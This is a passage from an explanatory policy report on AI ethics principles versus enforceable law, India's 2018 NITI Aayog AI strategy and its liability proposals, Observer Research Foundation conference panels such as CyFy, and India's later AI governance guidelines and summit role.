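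AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* argues that shared principles are useful because once an organisation makes a public promise, its employees, campaigners and academics can try to hold it to that promise. But two companies can sign the same principles and do opposite things. One may collect more data about minorities to make its model fair, while the other may collect less to protect their privacy. Chahal also cites a 2018 study in which ethical guidelines had almost no effect on the decisions of students and technology professionals. Hagendorff examined 22 major guidelines and concluded that they mostly do not change developers' decisions.

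Ray's brief argues for context-specific principles by comparing two uses of facial recognition. A mistake at Hyderabad airport delays a passenger, while a mistake when London's police use the technology can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. An error rate that is tolerable at the airport may be unacceptable in policing, so one rule for facial recognition will be either too strict or too lax. Birhane adds that a single framework imposes one culture's view of the problem. She compares this to breast cancer screening. Mammograms work in rich countries but do little to reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, see doctors later and have fewer treatments available.

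But governments can also use context as an excuse. Ray notes that a Chinese ambassador defended the mass surveillance and detention of Uyghurs in the name of "ethnic harmony". Some minimum standards therefore have to apply everywhere. Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* records that speakers discussing Thailand's approach at a UN-linked meeting on AI ethics wanted shared frameworks to be "localized, customized, but not compromised". The phrase doesn't specify who decides when a local version has compromised the shared framework.

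Enforceable rights would give that decision to a court or regulator. Birhane wanted governments to maintain, revise and enforce safeguards for individual rights. Chahal gave a practical reason for this by comparing AI with medicine. Doctors answer to licensing boards and ethics committees, and usually share the aim of helping the patient. AI developers have no comparable profession. Their employers' interests may conflict with those of the people a system scores, so a developer's conscience is weak protection when acting on it costs the company money.

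Tanuj Bhojwani of the Indian technology group iSPIRT doubted how much the law could do. In the 2019 journal, he observed that Facebook's share price rose after it announced that it expected a $5 billion fine. He also argued that Europe's data protection law helped the biggest firms, because they could afford large compliance teams and start-ups could not. The first point supports heavier penalties as much as it supports less regulation. The second is harder to answer, and it supports stricter duties for risky systems than for small or harmless ones.

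The policing example shows another limit of individual rights. A man in the first group who demands an explanation of his score will learn, correctly, that police have recorded many offences in his district, but he cannot see the bias from his own file. Somebody has to compare the groups to find it, so a right to an explanation needs a regulator or independent auditor with access to everyone's data.

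Chahal concluded that AI needs both principles and binding rules, including licences for developers of high-risk applications such as facial recognition. Combining them is more convincing than any of ORF's options alone, because a court cannot enforce fair treatment until someone has defined what is unfair in policing or lending. ORF's leaders later made a similar case in *Moving Horizons* (Saran, Nandi and Patil, 2024), which argued for regulation that anticipates and responds to risk.

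Binding AI law has since been introduced, but voluntary principles still exist alongside it. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but in June 2025 speakers at the UN's Internet Governance Forum were still weighing surface-level ethics against regulation that creates real accountability, according to Digital Watch's *WS #438* (2025).

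## What did governments and companies say about national AI policy?

India has no general AI law like the European Union's. Its government relies mainly on existing laws, sector regulators and voluntary commitments, much as its policy think tank, NITI Aayog, suggested in 2018. At CyFy, officials made only a few recorded remarks about AI policy, and searches found none by companies.

### India's 2018 strategy

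NITI Aayog published its *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* online on 4 June 2018. According to SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018), a government task force had called for a national AI mission that January, and a committee of top civil servants then asked NITI Aayog for a plan. Despite its title, the strategy is a discussion paper. NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, wrote in the introduction that it deliberately left out costs and details of execution until more people had been consulted.

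The aim, under the slogan "#AIforAll", was to use AI for social progress as well as economic growth. NITI Aayog chose five sectors where it expected large benefits to society and thought companies might not invest enough on their own: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. Kant admitted that India was some way from consistently producing pioneering AI. The plan was to adapt technology from elsewhere to Indian needs while building up research at home, with new centres for basic and applied work and a shared computing platform.

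NITI Aayog also wanted India to be a "garage" for developing countries, a place to work out solutions that others could use. It argued that what worked in India could "easily be extended" to other emerging economies, which seems optimistic. A model trained to spot disease in photographs of Punjabi wheat may be useless for Kenyan cassava, and Birhane's example of mammograms raises the same doubt about medicine. NITI Aayog also called India an "ideal test-bed", which means Indian patients and farmers would be the first to experience many of the errors.

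NITI Aayog suggested deciding liability for AI errors by a negligence test instead of strict liability. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour. Strict liability would require the developer to compensate the patient even if it had been careful, while under a negligence test the patient would have to show that the developer had been careless. NITI Aayog also suggested "safe harbours" to remove or limit the liability of developers who had taken proper steps to design, test, monitor and improve their product.

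NITI Aayog made two more proposals that would have protected companies. Under the first, each party would pay only its own share of the damages. If a court held the developer 80% responsible and the hospital 20%, and the developer went bankrupt, the patient would recover only a fifth of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the usual alternative, the patient could claim the full amount from the hospital. NITI Aayog also wanted courts to reject lawsuits based only on a fear of future harm.

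NITI Aayog argued that people should spend less effort on assigning liability and more on finding out which component failed. It pointed to aviation, where investigators study every accident to prevent the next one. But under the Montreal Convention, international airlines owe compensation for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, up to a set limit, without proof of fault. Investigators can look for causes while victims get paid, so the comparison is a weak argument against strict liability.

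NITI Aayog supported a data protection law, separate guidelines for each sector, and self-regulation. It preferred that companies explain how their systems reach decisions, and did not want to make them publish their code, because few customers could understand it. It also proposed an online marketplace for data, data labelling and finished AI models. Private firms would run most of it, under government standards such as those for anonymising personal data. The suggested customers included police forces that wanted to detect faces in camera footage.

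Companies contributed directly to the paper. NITI Aayog thanked Nvidia, Intel, IBM, McKinsey and the Indian software industry's trade body, and singled out the consultancy Accenture for a "special contribution". McKinsey was also the source for the paper's review of other countries' strategies. The acknowledgements do not show who suggested the liability rules, so they do not prove that companies wrote those rules for their own benefit.

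The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, objected to what the paper left out. In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, it called the absence of defence "worrying", since India was then chairing the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It was also surprised to find nothing on using AI to help disabled people, one of the ten subjects of the government's own task force.

### A panel without Indian officials

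CyFy discussed national AI strategies on 5 October 2018, in a main-hall panel called "In Pursuit of Autonomy: AI Policy and Ethics". In its description of the panel, the Observer Research Foundation said that states were leading the way on AI research and investment, and asked what problems AI and algorithmic decisions could cause in government and other services.

The listed speakers included officials from the German foreign ministry, the British High Commission and the Singaporean prime minister's office. Facebook and the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio each had one representative, and Vidushi Marda came from Article 19, which campaigns for free expression. ORF listed no Indian official, although India's AI strategy was an obvious subject.

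Searches found no record of what the panel said. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, published an eyewitness account of the 2018 conference, but it covers data, cyber security and a Microsoft peace campaign, not this panel.

Six weeks later, ORF and NITI Aayog held a two-day conference on the strategy in Mumbai, called AI for All. The Observer Research Foundation's *AI for All 2018 Conference Agenda* (2018) lists Kant and all four of the staff members whom NITI Aayog had credited with contributing to the strategy. They were to speak on the data marketplace, research, skills and a proposed AI alliance. The head of India's department of defence production was also due to give a keynote, although the strategy had left out defence. NITI Aayog's staff were absent from the CyFy panel, possibly because the agency was saving them for Mumbai.

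The Mumbai agenda also dealt more directly with developing countries. One panel, whose speakers included a Ugandan government adviser, asked what difficulties these countries faced in adopting AI and how the West could work with them. The Observer Research Foundation (2018) linked this in its announcement to growing rivalry between the United States and China, which had led other countries to assess and build their own capacities.

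ORF had worked with Indian diplomats on AI before either conference. *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the programme from India's disarmament mission for a meeting in Geneva that May, lists a panel on using AI in government, subtitled "Lessons from Emerging Economies", followed by one on rules for AI, subtitled "Lessons from the US and EU". The organisers thus looked to poorer countries for experience of using AI and to richer ones for ideas about governing it. Indian officials would later try to change this division.

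### What officials said at CyFy

In 2018, Indian officials said more about data than about AI. The two are related because developers need data to train their models. According to the Internet Governance Project, Indian legal thinking tended to treat data as a natural resource that the state holds in trust for the people. On this view, a government has much wider rights over the personal data it manages than a company, which can use data only as its users have agreed.

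The IT and law minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, told the conference that terrorists and the corrupt must not hide behind privacy, and that protecting data was the state's job. ORF's chairman, Sunjoy Joshi, was more doubtful about keeping data inside the country, saying that treating data like oil ignored how it moves across the internet.

This view of data is hard to reconcile with NITI Aayog's marketplace. Under the marketplace plan, a start-up that wanted scans to train its software would buy them from hospitals at an agreed price. If the state held the data in trust, officials could decide who got the scans and on what terms. Patients would have reason to worry about either arrangement, but more about the second if the government also wanted to use the data, because it would then be judging its own request.

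The clearest recorded remark about AI by an Indian official at CyFy came from Gulshan Rai, India's national cyber security coordinator, who admitted that officials did not completely understand what AI, 5G and internet-connected devices meant for security. Rai suggested breaking cyber security down into smaller problems, and said India wanted a single set of cyber norms that every country accepted rather than separate agreements between like-minded states.

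When CyFy met online two years later, Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, warned that governments and others were increasingly using AI for facial recognition "to oppress, rather than empower, citizens" (*Observer research foundation Cyfy2020 conference*, 2020). She said Australia's response was to work with "trusted partners" such as India on standards that reflected democratic values. She also announced a grant programme for Australian and Indian researchers to study AI, quantum computing and big data, and put Australia's investment in the partnership at more than A$12.5 million.

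Both approaches have weaknesses. A universal agreement needs the consent of the governments most likely to break it, as in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. A group of democracies can agree sooner, but its standards will not bind other countries, and trusted partners can also misuse facial recognition. Ray's warning about wrongful arrests came from London, and NITI Aayog had suggested selling face detection to the Indian police. Payne did not name any offending country or say what partners should do if one of them became an offender.

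The 2022 edition had more senior speakers on technology but added little about AI. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, opened it in conversation with ORF's president. LatestLY (2022) led its report with Al Olama's hopes for trade with India, while NDTV's *I'm Very Impressed By Your Minister* (2022) led with his praise for Indian foreign policy. India's junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, promised a "very simple and modern" data protection bill, according to ThePrint's *Data protection bill will be simple and modern* (2022), and called privacy a fundamental right. He spoke more warmly of privacy than Prasad had in 2018.

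ORF also returned that year to the idea of India as a supplier to developing countries. India was about to take over the G20 presidency, and ORF asked one panel whether the country could now export its digital services. Most examples in ORF's wider programme were shared public systems for tasks such as handling data, rather than AI.

### What India did next

NITI Aayog followed its strategy with *Towards Responsible AI for All*. According to OpenGov Asia, the paper set out broad ethical principles based on Indian law but covered only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. This scope soon looked dated because it left out general-purpose chatbots.

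The cabinet then approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, according to India's Press Information Bureau. The IT ministry (MeitY) appointed a committee in July 2025 to draft rules, and announced the resulting *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) on 5 November. The table compares these guidelines with the 2018 strategy, using the summary in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

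| Question | NITI Aayog, 2018 | IT ministry's committee, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for harm? | Negligent parties, with safe harbours for careful developers | Each party according to its function, the risk and the care it took |
| Which rules apply? | A data protection law, sector guidelines and self-regulation | Existing laws, targeted amendments and voluntary frameworks |
| Who oversees AI? | Ethics councils at research centres | A central governance group, an expert committee and a safety institute |
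| How do people learn from failures? | Investigations like those after air accidents | A national database of AI incidents |

The committee kept the preference for light regulation. One of its seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", puts responsible innovation before caution, all else being equal. The government's later list of the seven has no "Do No Harm" principle, despite the headline of SCC Online's *MeitY launches India’s AI Governance Guidance with ‘Do No Harm’ principle* (2025). A legal briefing on Mondaq traces the principles to a committee of India's central bank and notes that the guidelines propose no all-encompassing AI law "at this stage".

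The committee saw problems with relying on voluntary rules. The Press Information Bureau acknowledges that nobody can legally enforce the current voluntary frameworks, that it is unclear how developers, businesses and users should share liability, and that people often have no effective way to complain. The committee recommended compulsory complaint systems and human oversight in sensitive sectors, and its long-term plan includes new laws for new risks. A patient harmed by faulty software could complain under this plan, but the complaint would not settle who has to pay.

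The state's role has changed more than its approach to regulation. In 2018 NITI Aayog thought the government was not equipped to build data marketplaces and should mostly help private firms do so. By February 2026 the government's AIKosh platform offered more than 9,500 datasets, and the IndiaAI Mission gave developers subsidised access to over 38,000 specialised chips. Kant had planned for India to benefit from arriving late, but the government now wanted the country to depend less on foreign suppliers by developing its own models and the technology needed to run them.

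India also took a larger part in international talks. At the first global AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, Chandrasekhar called for international collaboration, according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist who had led the committee behind the guidelines, chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, the Carnegie Endowment reports. India was now helping to write the rules, a role the Geneva programme had associated with the United States and Europe.

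These later policies resemble some of what speakers said at CyFy, but no evidence shows that the conference influenced them. The IT ministry told its committee to draw on existing laws, developments abroad, published work and public comments. Rai's wish for universal norms is also an old theme of Indian diplomacy, so its reappearance would not show that CyFy had an influence.

### AI at the Raisina Dialogue

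ORF was already holding AI debates at the Raisina Dialogue before CyFy's last recorded edition in October 2022. Raisina held a panel on autonomous weapons in 2019 and another in 2022 on biased automated decisions, which the Observer Research Foundation's *Amoral Machines* (2022) presents as an artificial crisis that people have created by accident. Speakers on the 2022 panel included the EU's human rights envoy and Lydia Kostopoulos, who had been on CyFy's 2018 panel on AI in war and returned to CyFy that October.

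The two conferences therefore shared subjects and sometimes speakers for several years. Technology was still prominent at Raisina in 2025. The Observer Research Foundation's *Conference Booklet* (2025) lists a featured address on the opening evening by Nandan Nilekani, co-founder of the software company Infosys, on India's progress in technology. A dinner afterwards covered payments, data flows and cyber security in the Indo-Pacific, subjects that would once have suited CyFy well.
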